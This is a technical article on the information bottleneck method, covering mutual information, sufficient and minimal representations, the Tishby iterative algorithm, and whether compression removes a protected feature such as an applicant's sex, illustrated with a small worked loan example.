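# The information bottleneck and invariance: compressing data, keeping what predicts the target, and removing a protected feature

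## Sufficient, compressed and invariant representations

The information bottleneck is a method for compressing data while keeping the information that helps predict another variable. Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced it in 1999, when they worked out how to trade compression against prediction. The method comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information in bits. Machine learning researchers first used it for clustering, and later as a training objective for neural networks and a proposed explanation of why they work.

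In a speech recogniser, the input X is a recording, the target Y is the words spoken, and the representation T is the string of numbers that the first part of the system passes to the rest. T is a function of X, possibly a random one, so the same recording may give a slightly different T on each run. If the designer also wants T to carry no information about who is speaking, the speaker's identity is a protected feature, S. In a lending system, S might be the applicant's sex. Removing S is difficult because it may help to predict Y, and the bottleneck objective has no term for it.

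As a small numerical example, let X consist of three independent fair bits, S, V and N. The probability that Y = 1 depends only on the sum S + V, and is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 when the sum is 0, 1 or 2, respectively. These variables could describe made-up loan applications, where S is the applicant's sex, V is whether they have savings, N is the colour of the ink on the form, and Y is whether they repay.

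### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of uncertainty that depends only on the probabilities and has three properties. It should vary continuously with them. It should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. And if a choice splits into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts. Only one formula fits, up to the choice of unit:

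H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Shannon didn't rely much on this derivation, and wrote that the real justification of such definitions lies in their implications. One implication is that the best strategy for identifying the value of A with yes-or-no questions needs between H and H + 1 questions on average. For example, suppose A is "a" half the time, "b" a quarter of the time, and "c" or "d" an eighth of the time each. Asking "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?", until the value is known, takes 1.75 questions on average, and the entropy is exactly 1.75 bits.

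Let h(p) be the entropy of an outcome with two possible values, one of which has probability p. A fair coin has entropy h(0.5) = 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 10% of the time has h(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty about A that remains after one learns B. Shannon showed that it never exceeds H(A), although a single observation can leave one less certain than before. In the example, someone who knows that S = 0 has 0.881 bits of uncertainty about Y (calculated below). If they then learn that V = 1, the sum is 1, Y becomes a coin flip, and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. If they instead learn that V = 0, it falls to 0.469 bits. The average of the two is 0.734 bits.

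Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Mutual information is symmetric, so A carries as much information about B as B does about A. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and relabelling the values of either variable does not change it.

How much information does the whole input carry about Y? Everything needed is in this table.

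| S + V | How often | Chance that Y = 1 | Remaining entropy of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.469 bits |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.469 bits |

The overall chance that Y = 1 is ¼ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.9 = 0.5, so H(Y) = 1 bit. The weighted average of the last column is H(Y|X) = ¼ × 0.469 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0.469 = 0.734 bits. Therefore, **I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.266 bits**.

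Calculating I(S;Y) requires averaging over V. When S = 0, the sum is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the probability that Y = 1 is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3. When S = 1, the same calculation gives 0.7. Since h(0.3) = h(0.7) = 0.881, the uncertainty about Y that remains after observing S is 0.881 bits, and **I(S;Y) = 0.119 bits**. By symmetry, I(V;Y) is also 0.119 bits.

Mutual information captures a difference between X and S that accuracy misses. Guessing Y = S is right 70% of the time, and seeing all of X can't improve on that. But a guesser who sees all of X also knows how reliable each guess is, because the guess is right 90% of the time when S and V agree and only 50% of the time when they differ.

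The remaining measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]

The divergence of P from Q is roughly the average number of extra questions needed when the questions are planned around Q but the outcomes follow P. It is zero only if P and Q agree, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution of A and B from the one they would have if they were independent. Equivalently, I(X;Y) is the average divergence of the distribution of Y given a particular input from the overall distribution of Y. This gives a check on the first result. When S + V is 0 or 2, the divergence from a fair coin is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and when the sum is 1 it is zero, so the average is half of 0.531, or about 0.266 bits.

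### Processing cannot add information

A and B are conditionally independent given C if learning B adds no information about A once you know C, that is, if I(A;B|C) = 0. Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Xie's *Lecture 4*, from an information theory course at Duke University, gives the example of two independent coin tosses and their sum. The tosses share no information, but given the sum they share half a bit, because half the time the sum is 1 and then either toss determines the other. S and V in the running example behave the same way.

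Three variables form a Markov chain A → B → C when A and C are conditionally independent given B. Xie explains this in terms of time, with the past and the future independent given the present. For representations, the chain is Y → X → T, because T is computed from X alone and so can be related to Y only through X. The arrows don't represent causation, and the chain also holds in reverse.

The data processing inequality follows: I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference", as Xie words it. The proof takes two lines. The information that a pair of variables carries about Y is what the first carries plus what the second adds, and one may take the pair in either order:

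I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X)

I(X,T;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T)

The last term of the first line is zero because of the Markov chain. So I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T), which is never negative. In the example, no T can carry more than 0.266 bits of information about Y, however complex the network that computes it.

### Sufficient and minimal

T is sufficient for Y when I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that T keeps all the information X carries about Y. Ronald Fisher introduced the idea around 1920, before information theory existed, for the problem of estimating an unknown parameter from a sample. Xie uses the example of a bent coin that is tossed n times, with only the number of heads written down. Given that there were k heads, every order of heads and tails is equally likely, whatever the coin's bias. The order therefore carries no further information about the bias and can be discarded.

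Sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve, since T = X is always sufficient. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, remark that such a statistic only "copies" the information instead of extracting it. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where the brain's sensory input is already sufficient for anything the brain could infer from it. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) therefore proposes looking for neural codes that are both sufficient and minimal.

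In the classical definition, a sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. It is the coarsest grouping of the inputs that loses no information about Y. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) offers a more practical reading, in which any further irreversible processing of a minimal statistic loses some information about Y.

In the running example, X holds 3 bits, and the pair (S, V) is also sufficient but holds only 2. The inputs with S = 0, V = 1 can be merged with those with S = 1, V = 0, because both give Y the same probability, 0.5. This leaves the sum S + V, which is still sufficient and has an entropy of ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Its three values give Y different probabilities (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), so merging any of them would lose information about Y.

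When a representation T may be random, its size is I(X;T), the information it keeps about the input X. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, recast minimal representations as the sufficient representations with the smallest I(X;T). Compression means lowering I(X;T), which has little to do with how many coordinates T has, as *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) states explicitly. For example, a thousand coordinates that all repeat the same fair bit contain one bit of information in total.

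Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that, outside the exponential families, the dimension of a sufficient statistic depends on the sample size, so there may be no compact summary that keeps all the relevant information. The 1999 method relaxes the requirement of exact sufficiency, allowing T to lose a little information about Y in exchange for a shorter description.

### A nuisance and a protected feature

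So far, the only information to discard has been information that is useless for predicting Y. Researchers call its source a nuisance. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance as a variable that affects the data and is independent of the target. The ink colour N is a nuisance, with I(N;Y) = 0, and the sum S + V is sufficient without it.

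S is not a nuisance, because it carries 0.119 bits about Y. It is protected because someone decided, for reasons such as fairness or privacy, that T should carry no information about it. No calculation on X and Y would single it out. In the example, V has the same statistical relation to Y as S does, but V is not protected. A theorem about nuisances therefore doesn't automatically apply to protected features, although the term "invariance" is used for both.

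T is invariant to S when the leakage, I(T;S), is zero. This requires T to be uninformative about S, which is weaker than requiring T to stay constant when S changes. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* draws this distinction for nuisances. For example, suppose S is binary and N is a fair coin flip independent of S. Let T equal S when N = 0 and the opposite of S when N = 1. Changing S in any given input then changes T, but T is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever S is, so the leakage is zero. Zero leakage guarantees only that T alone carries no information about S, and anyone who also knows N can recover S from T.

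### Three wishes

A designer may therefore want a representation to predict Y, be short, and carry no information about S. Similar lists go back at least to *Visual Representations* (2014), which defines an optimal representation as a minimal sufficient statistic that is invariant, though only to nuisances.

A representation T can be sufficient, compressed or invariant without being all three. T = X predicts Y as well as any representation can, but it is as long as possible and contains S. A constant T is as short as possible and contains no information about S, but it is useless for predicting Y. The pair (V, N) also contains no information about S, but it includes an unnecessary bit for the colour of the ink.

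The representations T = S and T = V each keep 1 bit of the input and carry 0.119 bits about Y, so any objective built only from I(X;T) and I(T;Y) gives them the same score. But T = S has a leakage of 1 bit, the maximum possible, while T = V has none. To prefer V, a designer needs an objective that includes S or some further fact about the problem that favors V.

The bottleneck objective combines those two quantities. Achille and Soatto list sufficiency, minimality and invariance as separate requirements. They note that the objective does not constrain invariance, but argue that invariance to nuisances follows anyway. Many other objectives have been proposed since 1999, often with similar names and similar claims that they produce "invariant" or "relevant" representations. For each one, we need to check which of the three requirements it actually expresses.

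## The 1999 method: trading compression against prediction

Lossy compression needs a rule for which losses matter. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies lossy compression, uses a distortion function d(x,t), which measures how badly the codeword t, one of the possible values of T, represents the input x. An encoder is a table of probabilities p(t|x) for sending each input to each codeword. It is hard if it always sends a given input to the same codeword, and soft otherwise. The problem is to find the encoder with the smallest I(X;T) among those whose average distortion stays below a chosen limit. I(X;T) is the right measure of length because, over long batches of inputs, each codeword covers about 2^H(X|T) of the roughly 2^H(X) typical inputs, so about 2^I(X;T) codewords are enough.

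The theory requires someone to choose the distortion function d first, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, saw as its main weakness. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so a speech recogniser could compress the recording greatly without losing a word. But nobody can write down the "correct" distortion function for sound, because nobody knows exactly which parts of the signal a listener uses. Choosing one amounts to "an arbitrary feature selection". In the running example, a distortion function that counts wrongly reconstructed bits would give the colour of the ink the same importance as the applicant's savings.

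The 1999 method uses a second variable, Y, to define what is relevant in X. If X is a speech recording, for example, the relevant part is the words when Y is the transcript and the voice when Y is the speaker's identity. The user chooses Y and supplies the joint distribution of X and Y, but doesn't need to specify a distortion function.

### The objective

The information bottleneck is the problem of finding the encoder p(t|x) that minimises

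L = I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where T depends on Y only through X. The number β (beta) sets the price of prediction in units of compression: at β = 5, keeping one more bit of the input is worthwhile only if it brings at least a fifth of a bit about Y. One can equally fix a budget for I(X;T) and maximise I(T;Y) within it. Information theorists had studied an equivalent problem before 1999, as Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, point out.

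The 1999 argument for using mutual information to measure relevance was mostly intuitive. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) reviews a more concrete justification that came later. Suppose a receiver sees T, assigns a probability to each value of Y, and incurs a loss of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it assigned to the value that occurs. The lowest possible average loss is H(Y|T), which equals H(Y) − I(T;Y). Maximising I(T;Y) therefore minimises this "logarithmic loss", the same loss that most neural network classifiers minimise in training.

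Here is how three fixed encoders score in the running example.

| Encoder | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = V | 1 | 0.119 | 1 − 0.119β | 0.64 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| T = S + V | 1.5 | 0.266 | 1.5 − 0.266β | 0.70 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The constant has the lowest, and so best, score until β reaches about 5.65, and S + V has the lowest from there on. T = V scores lower than S + V only when β is below 3.4, where the constant scores lower than both, so T = V is never the best choice. These scores don't include the leakage from S + V.

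These are only three of infinitely many encoders, and some soft ones do better. To find them, we need the conditions that an optimal encoder satisfies.

### Where the distortion comes from

The proof of the data processing inequality showed that the information about Y lost in going from X to T is I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T). This loss is also an average divergence. Each input x comes with a distribution p(y|x) over the target, each codeword t comes with a distribution p(y|t), and the loss is the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) over inputs and the codewords they go to. Substituting this into the objective gives

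L = I(X;T) + β × average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) − β I(X;Y)

The last term does not depend on the encoder. The remaining terms have exactly the form of a rate-distortion problem, with the divergence as the distortion function. This distortion function follows from measuring relevance by I(T;Y) rather than being chosen separately, so Tishby and his colleagues proposed it as the "correct" one for this problem.

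There is one complication. In ordinary rate-distortion theory d(x,t) stays fixed, while here p(y|t) changes whenever the encoder does. To find the optimum, change p(t|x) slightly for a single input, keeping that input's probabilities summing to 1. The first term of L changes at the rate p(x) log₂[p(t|x)/p(t)], and the second at the rate β p(x) D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)). The change in p(y|t) has no first-order effect, because p(y|t) is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs sent to t, and that average already minimises the expected divergence. At the optimum, no such shift of probability between codewords can improve L, so log₂[p(t|x)/p(t)] + β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) must be the same for every codeword that x uses. Solving for p(t|x) gives the encoder, and the laws of probability supply the other two equations:

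p(t|x) = [p(t)/Z(x)] × 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)))

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), summed over x

p(y|t) = [1/p(t)] Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x), summed over x

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for x sum to 1. The method tends to assign an input to codewords that are already common and that give similar predictions about Y. Increasing β gives more weight to this similarity relative to how common the codeword is.

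The equations are circular because the encoder depends on p(y|t), which depends on the encoder. This is why Tishby and colleagues called them a formal solution. The input enters the encoder equation only through p(y|x), so two inputs with the same p(y|x) get the same codeword probabilities. The encoder is therefore already invariant to any other differences between them.

### The iterative algorithm

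The 1999 algorithm applies the three equations in turn. Starting from an initial encoder, it computes p(t) and p(y|t), uses them to compute a new encoder, and repeats until the encoder stops changing. It generalises the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which iterates in the same way for a fixed distortion function.

In the running example at β = 5, suppose the updates start from T = V. Y = 1 then has probability 0.7 given codeword 1 and 0.3 given codeword 0. Inputs with S + V = 1 have p(Y = 1|x) = 0.5, which is equally far from both, so the first update splits them evenly between the codewords. For inputs with S + V = 2, the divergence is 0.168 bits from codeword 1 and 1.146 bits from codeword 0, so the odds in favour of codeword 1 are 2^(5 × 0.978), or about 30 to 1. Inputs with S + V = 0 go to codeword 0 with the same odds. This update lowers the objective from 0.41 to −0.120, which is lower than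 any value in the table for β = 5. Further updates lower it to −0.121 and reduce the odds to about 21 to 1.

Each update never raises the same quantity, which has a fixed lower bound, so the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best encoder. The quantity is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not in all three together, and Tishby and his colleagues state that their proof does not imply a unique solution. In the most extreme case, T starts out independent of X. Every codeword then gives the same prediction, the divergences are all equal, and the encoder never changes at any β.

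The number of codewords also matters. In the example, an encoder with a third codeword, which takes 88% of the inputs with S + V = 1 and 36% of the others, reaches −0.139, but the run above cannot find it. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, note that once a codeword has probability zero, the factor p(t) keeps it at zero. They recommend starting with as many codewords as there are inputs. In their experience, the starting point otherwise makes little difference because the objective is "smooth enough".

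Bruno and Vaccaro proved in October 2026 that computing the optimal value is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. Their proof converts the question of whether a network contains k points that are all linked to each other into a bottleneck problem. In this problem, X is a random link with a direction and Y is one of its two ends, and the answer can be read from the optimal value. Even approximating the value to within an error slightly smaller than 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, is NP-hard. They multiply I(X;T) by beta, and their result covers every fixed rational value of beta between 0 and 1, which corresponds to β above 1 here. Data from real applications may well be easier than these constructed cases, but users of the algorithm have no general guarantee that its result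 is near the optimum.

Strouse and Schwab also changed the objective, replacing I(X;T) with the entropy H(T). The two differ by H(T|X), the randomness the encoder adds. Unlike the original objective, theirs penalizes this randomness, so their algorithm produces hard encoders. They argue that H(T) better reflects the resources needed to store T, as opposed to those needed to transmit it.

Both algorithms need the full table of p(x,y), which is realistic for word counts but not for photographs. For photographs, researchers later replaced the exact objective with bounds that a neural network can optimise.

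### The curve of optimal trade-offs

Each encoder is a point on a plot with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. The upper edge of the achievable region is the bottleneck curve. It never falls, because raising the limit on I(X;T) still allows every encoder that was allowed before. It is concave, because two encoders can be mixed by choosing between them at random and recording the choice in the codeword. The mixture's I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are then weighted averages of the two encoders' values.

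This is why T = V is never optimal. An encoder that sends S + V two thirds of the time, and a blank symbol otherwise, keeps 1 bit of the input, the same as V, but carries 0.177 bits about Y, compared with 0.119 for V. V lies well below the straight line between the constant and S + V, and a point below such a line is not optimal for any β.

Where the curve is smooth, its slope at the optimum for a given β is 1/β. The slope is at most 1 because, by the data processing inequality, T can't carry more information about Y than it keeps about X. The curves therefore can't leave the origin with infinite slope, as the 1999 paper says they do. By the same inequality, when β ≤ 1 the objective is at least (1 − β) I(T;Y), which is never negative, so the constant encoder, which scores 0, is optimal.

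The constant encoder usually remains optimal for a range of β above 1. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) states that, in general, only values above a critical β trace the interior of the curve. In the running example, the critical value is 3.125. Just above it, the best encoders are very soft, and their codewords barely change the odds on Y. The value of 5.65 in the comparison above therefore holds only among the three fixed encoders.

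As β grows without limit, keeping information about Y takes priority over compression. The 1999 paper describes this limit as "arbitrarily detailed quantization", but the only useful detail is what changes p(y|x). In the running example, the optimum approaches S + V, the minimal sufficient statistic, and ignores the ink colour at every β. It reaches S + V only in the limit, because at any finite β the encoder equation gives every input some probability of being assigned to each codeword in use.

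### The Gaussian case

The equations rarely have a closed-form solution, but they do when X is a fair bit and Y is X flipped with probability p. Zaidi and colleagues give the optimal T as X flipped with some probability q. This T carries 1 − h(q) bits about X and 1 − h(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)) bits about Y.

*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solves the most informative exception, in which X and Y are lists of numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution. All the dependence between such variables is linear, and the optimal representation is also linear, T = AX + noise, where A is a matrix. The noise is essential because a continuous T that copied X exactly would keep infinitely many bits.

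The solution breaks X into directions, the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ(x|y)Σ(x)⁻¹, where Σ(x) is the covariance of X and Σ(x|y) is its covariance once Y is known. The eigenvalue λ of a direction is the fraction of the variance of X along it that knowledge of Y leaves unexplained. A direction with λ near 0 is closely tied to Y, and one with λ = 1 is unrelated to it. Each direction enters T when β reaches

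β = 1/(1 − λ)

With four directions whose eigenvalues are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the thresholds for β are 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10. The representation is pure noise at β = 1, contains two directions at β = 3, and contains all four above β = 10. Each direction's weight is zero at its threshold and grows with β, so the number of dimensions jumps while both information quantities change smoothly. When T contains a single direction, it keeps ½ log₂[(β − 1)(1 − λ)/λ] bits of X, which is zero at the threshold.

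Canonical correlation analysis, a 1935 method for finding the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of measurements, gives these same directions. In that method the analyst decides how many directions to keep, usually by a significance test, whereas in the bottleneck β determines both the number of directions and the weight of each. For each direction, 1 − λ is the squared correlation between X and Y, so the threshold is one divided by that squared correlation. The running example isn't Gaussian, but the same rule happens to work there. The squared correlation between S + V and Y is 0.32, which gives a threshold of 1/0.32 = 3.125.

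*On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (Park, Fahs and Assaad, 2026) extends this analysis to stable distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian but whose other members produce extreme values so often that their variance is infinite. When X is Y plus independent noise, both from the same family, the best linear encoder again has a critical β, so such thresholds seem to be a fairly general feature of the bottleneck. Above that value, linear encoders are strictly worse than the true optimum in every case except the Gaussian one, although the gap closes as the allowed I(X;T) grows.

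### When the target is a function of the input

In many classification problems each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that varying β does not trace the information bottleneck curve in this case.

When Y is a function of X, the curve consists of two straight lines. It rises with slope 1 from the origin to the point where I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both equal H(Y), then runs flat. The encoder T = Y sits at this corner. Because the rising part has slope 1, the corner is optimal for every finite β above 1, and a constant encoder is optimal for every β below 1. At β = 1, all the points on the rising line tie. Sweeping β therefore does not trace out representations of intermediate size.

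Their remedy is to maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)², with β now on the compression term. Squaring penalises each further bit of I(X;T) more than the one before, so even when the trade-off curve is a straight line, it has a single best point, which moves as β changes. The squared version can also find every point that the original objective can, at a different β.

They tested both objectives on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using a network with a noisy two-number bottleneck and keeping the best of 20 runs at each β. The original objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each of the ten digits, and total collapse. The collapse came at a weight on I(X;T) of about 0.45, whereas the theory predicts 1. They attributed the gap to imperfect optimisation. The squared objective gave 10 clusters at β = 0.05, 6 at 0.2, 3 at 0.5 and 1 at 2.

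The remedy works, but it also showed that a representation can be optimal in the bottleneck sense without being meaningful, just as it can be optimal without being invariant. With three clusters, one run put the digit 1 in a cluster of its own, 7 in another, and the remaining eight digits in the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The digits are about equally common, so any grouping of sizes eight, one and one gets nearly the same score. Every point on the rising line also has an even less interesting solution, which reports the correct label with some probability and a fixed symbol otherwise.

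The failure fades gradually as noise enters the labels. If Y is within a small distance ε of being a function of X, every solution the original objective finds lies within roughly ε log(1/ε) of the corner. The running example avoids the failure because every input leaves both values of Y possible, which is enough to make the curve bend throughout. Kolchinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is an advantage for someone who only wants the most compressed representation that loses nothing about Y, since nearly any β will find that representation.

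### How many codewords are enough

A bound from 1975 shows that |X| + 1 codewords are always enough. *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (2023) showed that for some distributions with three or more inputs, optimal encoders at low rates need all |X| + 1. Before that result, some researchers believed |X| codewords were enough, and *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) incorrectly states as a theorem that |X| suffice for every point on the curve.

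In *On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck*, Tang and Chen (2026) attribute the mistake to treating the objective and the curve as the same thing. For any fixed β, |X| codewords are enough to minimise the objective. But the curve can contain straight segments, and reaching a point inside one may take an extra codeword. They settled the remaining case in October 2026, showing that two codewords always suffice if X has only two values.

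They also note that when the target has two values, the bound improves to k + 1 codewords, where k is the number of distinct values of the ratio p(x|Y = 1)/p(x|Y = 0). The running example has eight inputs but only three distinct ratios, one for each value of S + V, so four codewords are enough, compared with nine under the general bound.

None of this helps much if X is a photograph. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (Hirche and Winter, 2020) gives a bound that depends on the number of labels instead. Merging codewords whose predictions about Y differ by no more than a tolerance ε leaves at most (2/ε)^|Y| codewords, where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels and ε = 0.01, that is 40,000 codewords, however large the images are, and the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 0.16 bits. That is far fewer codewords than possible images, but the guarantee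 is still crude, because the target in the running example has only 0.266 bits to lose.

### Reducing the input first

A more exact way to shrink the problem is to replace X with a sufficient statistic before running the bottleneck. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proved that this preserves the curve and the minimum of the objective at every β, and that the optimal encoders correspond. He credits Peter Harremoës and Tishby with a brief remark making this point in 2007, which nobody had developed into a general theorem.

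The proof starts with any encoder of X and groups the inputs by their value of the sufficient statistic Z. Within each group, it replaces every input's codeword probabilities with the group average. This leaves I(T;Y) unchanged, because inputs with the same Z give the same distribution over Y. It reduces I(X;T) by exactly I(X;T|Z), the information T held about differences between inputs with the same Z. An encoder with I(X;T|Z) > 0 therefore can't be optimal.

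The result explains both special cases above. For Gaussian variables, the best linear prediction of Y from X is a sufficient statistic, so T never needs more dimensions than that prediction has. When Y is a function of X, Y itself is the statistic, and the problem reduces to compressing Y while predicting Y, which is why the curve is a straight line up to the corner. The theorem requires exact sufficiency for the particular target, and a statistic that is sufficient for one target may not be for another. Armstrong leaves open the case where sufficiency is only approximate.

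In the running example Z is S + V, and the table of eight inputs shrinks to three rows. The encoder T = V wastes half a bit, because half the time the sum is 1, and V then reveals which of the two bits was on. The averaging step removes this waste by sending inputs with a sum of 1 to either codeword with equal probability. The new encoder keeps 0.5 bits of X, still carries 0.119 bits about Y, and beats V by half a bit at every β. The drawback is that it is equivalent to flipping a coin and passing on either V or S, without saying which. V, which carries no information about the applicant's sex, is therefore not optimal at any β, and the encoder that improves on it reports the applicant's sex half of the time.

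## What compression removes and what it keeps

The two terms of the bottleneck objective, I(X;T) and I(T;Y), depend only on the encoder and the joint distribution p(x,y), so the choice of protected feature S does not affect the solutions. Suppose two lenders hold the same records, and one wants to protect the applicant's sex while the other wants to protect their savings. If both give the algorithm the same table and the same β, they get the same solutions. This is true even if S is stored in a separate file rather than in X, because the objective is computed without that file.

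Any invariance to S therefore comes only from how S happens to be related to X and Y. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, give this as the main difference between the bottleneck and their own problem, which names a feature to remove. The limitation applies to any method that trains without labels for the unwanted feature. As Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) put it in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, "there is no way to tell whether a predictive factor is biased". Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, therefore add I(T;S) = 0 as a separate constraint.

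Compression still removes a great deal without being told to, and there is a theorem about what it removes.

### The theorem about nuisances

Achille and Soatto proved that if N is a nuisance and T is sufficient for Y, then

I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the number of bits T carries about the input minus the number it carries about the target. If T is sufficient and this difference is small, T can't carry much information about any nuisance.

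The proof starts from the fact that the encoder computes T from X alone. By the data processing inequality, T can't carry more information about the pair (Y, N) than about X:

I(T;Y,N) ≤ I(X;T)

The chain rule splits the left-hand side into what T says about N and what it says about Y once N is known:

I(T;Y,N) = I(T;N) + I(T;Y|N)

Together these give I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(T;Y|N). Because N is independent of Y, learning N alone leaves the uncertainty about Y at H(Y). Learning N in addition to T can only lower the uncertainty that remains, or leave it as it was. Therefore

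I(T;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|T,N) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|T) = I(T;Y)

Replacing I(T;Y|N) with the smaller I(T;Y) gives I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(T;Y), which holds for every representation. If T is also sufficient, I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y), and the theorem follows.

The proof needs N to be independent of Y. Achille and Soatto reject an alternative definition of a nuisance, I(Y;N|X) = 0, as too weak. It requires only that N add nothing about Y once X is known. If the input determines the label, every variable meets this condition, so everything would count as a nuisance. In the running example, the applicant's sex would count as one because it is part of X.

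### The converse and its residual

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a T with many spare bits might still carry nothing about the nuisances anyone cares about. But Achille and Soatto also show that the spare bits must be about some nuisance. When Y is discrete, one can always construct a nuisance N that, together with Y, determines X. N is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of Y. With the possible inputs put in some order, X is the input at quantile N of p(x|y), where y is the label.

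For this N, the first inequality in the proof becomes an equality, and

I(T;N) = I(X;T) − I(X;Y) − ε, where ε = I(T;Y|N) − I(X;Y)

The residual ε arises because knowing N can make T more informative about Y. It can't be negative, for the reason given in the proof. It also can't exceed H(Y|X), because I(T;Y|N) is at most H(Y), and H(Y) − I(X;Y) = H(Y|X).

If Y is a function of X, then H(Y|X) = 0 and the residual vanishes. The minimal sufficient representation is then T = Y, which has no spare bits, so it is invariant to every nuisance. Any larger sufficient representation leaks information about at least one. In this case, minimality and invariance to nuisances are the same requirement, and a designer can get the second by asking for the first. Achille and Soatto conclude that the bottleneck objective yields an invariant representation in the limit where prediction takes priority. (They put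 beta on I(X;T), so this is β → 0 in their notation and β → ∞ here.)

The theorem also applies to networks with several layers. If layer T₁ feeds into layer T₂, and T₂ is still sufficient, then T₂'s information about any nuisance is at most I(T₁;T₂) − I(X;Y). Restricting the flow of information between the two layers, for example by adding noise, therefore lowers this limit.

### Noisy labels

Achille and Soatto say that the residual can usually be ignored because H(Y|X) is zero or much smaller than I(X;T). That is reasonable for photographs of digits, where the image nearly always determines the label, but less reasonable for loans. In the running example, H(Y|X) is 0.734 bits, about half of the 1.5 bits in the minimal sufficient representation S + V.

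The difference matters because S + V is not invariant to every nuisance. One nuisance is whether S and V agree. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 when they differ and also 0.5 when they agree, since the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5. Agreement is therefore independent of Y, so it is a nuisance by definition. But S + V determines it completely, because a sum of 1 means that the two bits differ and any other sum means that they agree. The leakage is 1 bit, within the theorem's limit of 1.5 − 0.266 = 1.234 bits. No sufficient representation can avoid this leakage, because agreement separates the applicants whose repayment can be predicted with 90% accuracy from those whose probability of repaying is 0.5.

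*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* gives a general formula for this overhead. The minimal sufficient representation T keeps I(X;Y) + H(T|Y) bits, so the overhead is H(T|Y), which is zero only if the label identifies which prediction the input called for. Here a repaid loan could have come from an applicant with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of repaying, and the overhead is the same 1.234 bits. The theorem's limit therefore stays above zero, however much we compress a sufficient T.

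*When sufficiency is insufficient* states a stronger form of the theorem, that a minimal and sufficient code is "necessarily invariant to all nuisance variation". This is false for an ordinary noisy label, but correct for the problem in that paper, where the target is the whole vector of probabilities p(y|x). That vector is a function of the input, so the residual is zero. Agreement between S and V is not independent of the vector, so it no longer counts as a nuisance.

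Optimal encoders remove the ink colour N at every β because they use only S + V, which is independent of the ink. Armstrong's theorem also covers encoders that are slightly worse than optimal, which is useful because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. If the objective is within δ bits of its minimum, T carries at most δ bits about differences between inputs with the same S + V, and therefore at most δ bits about the ink.

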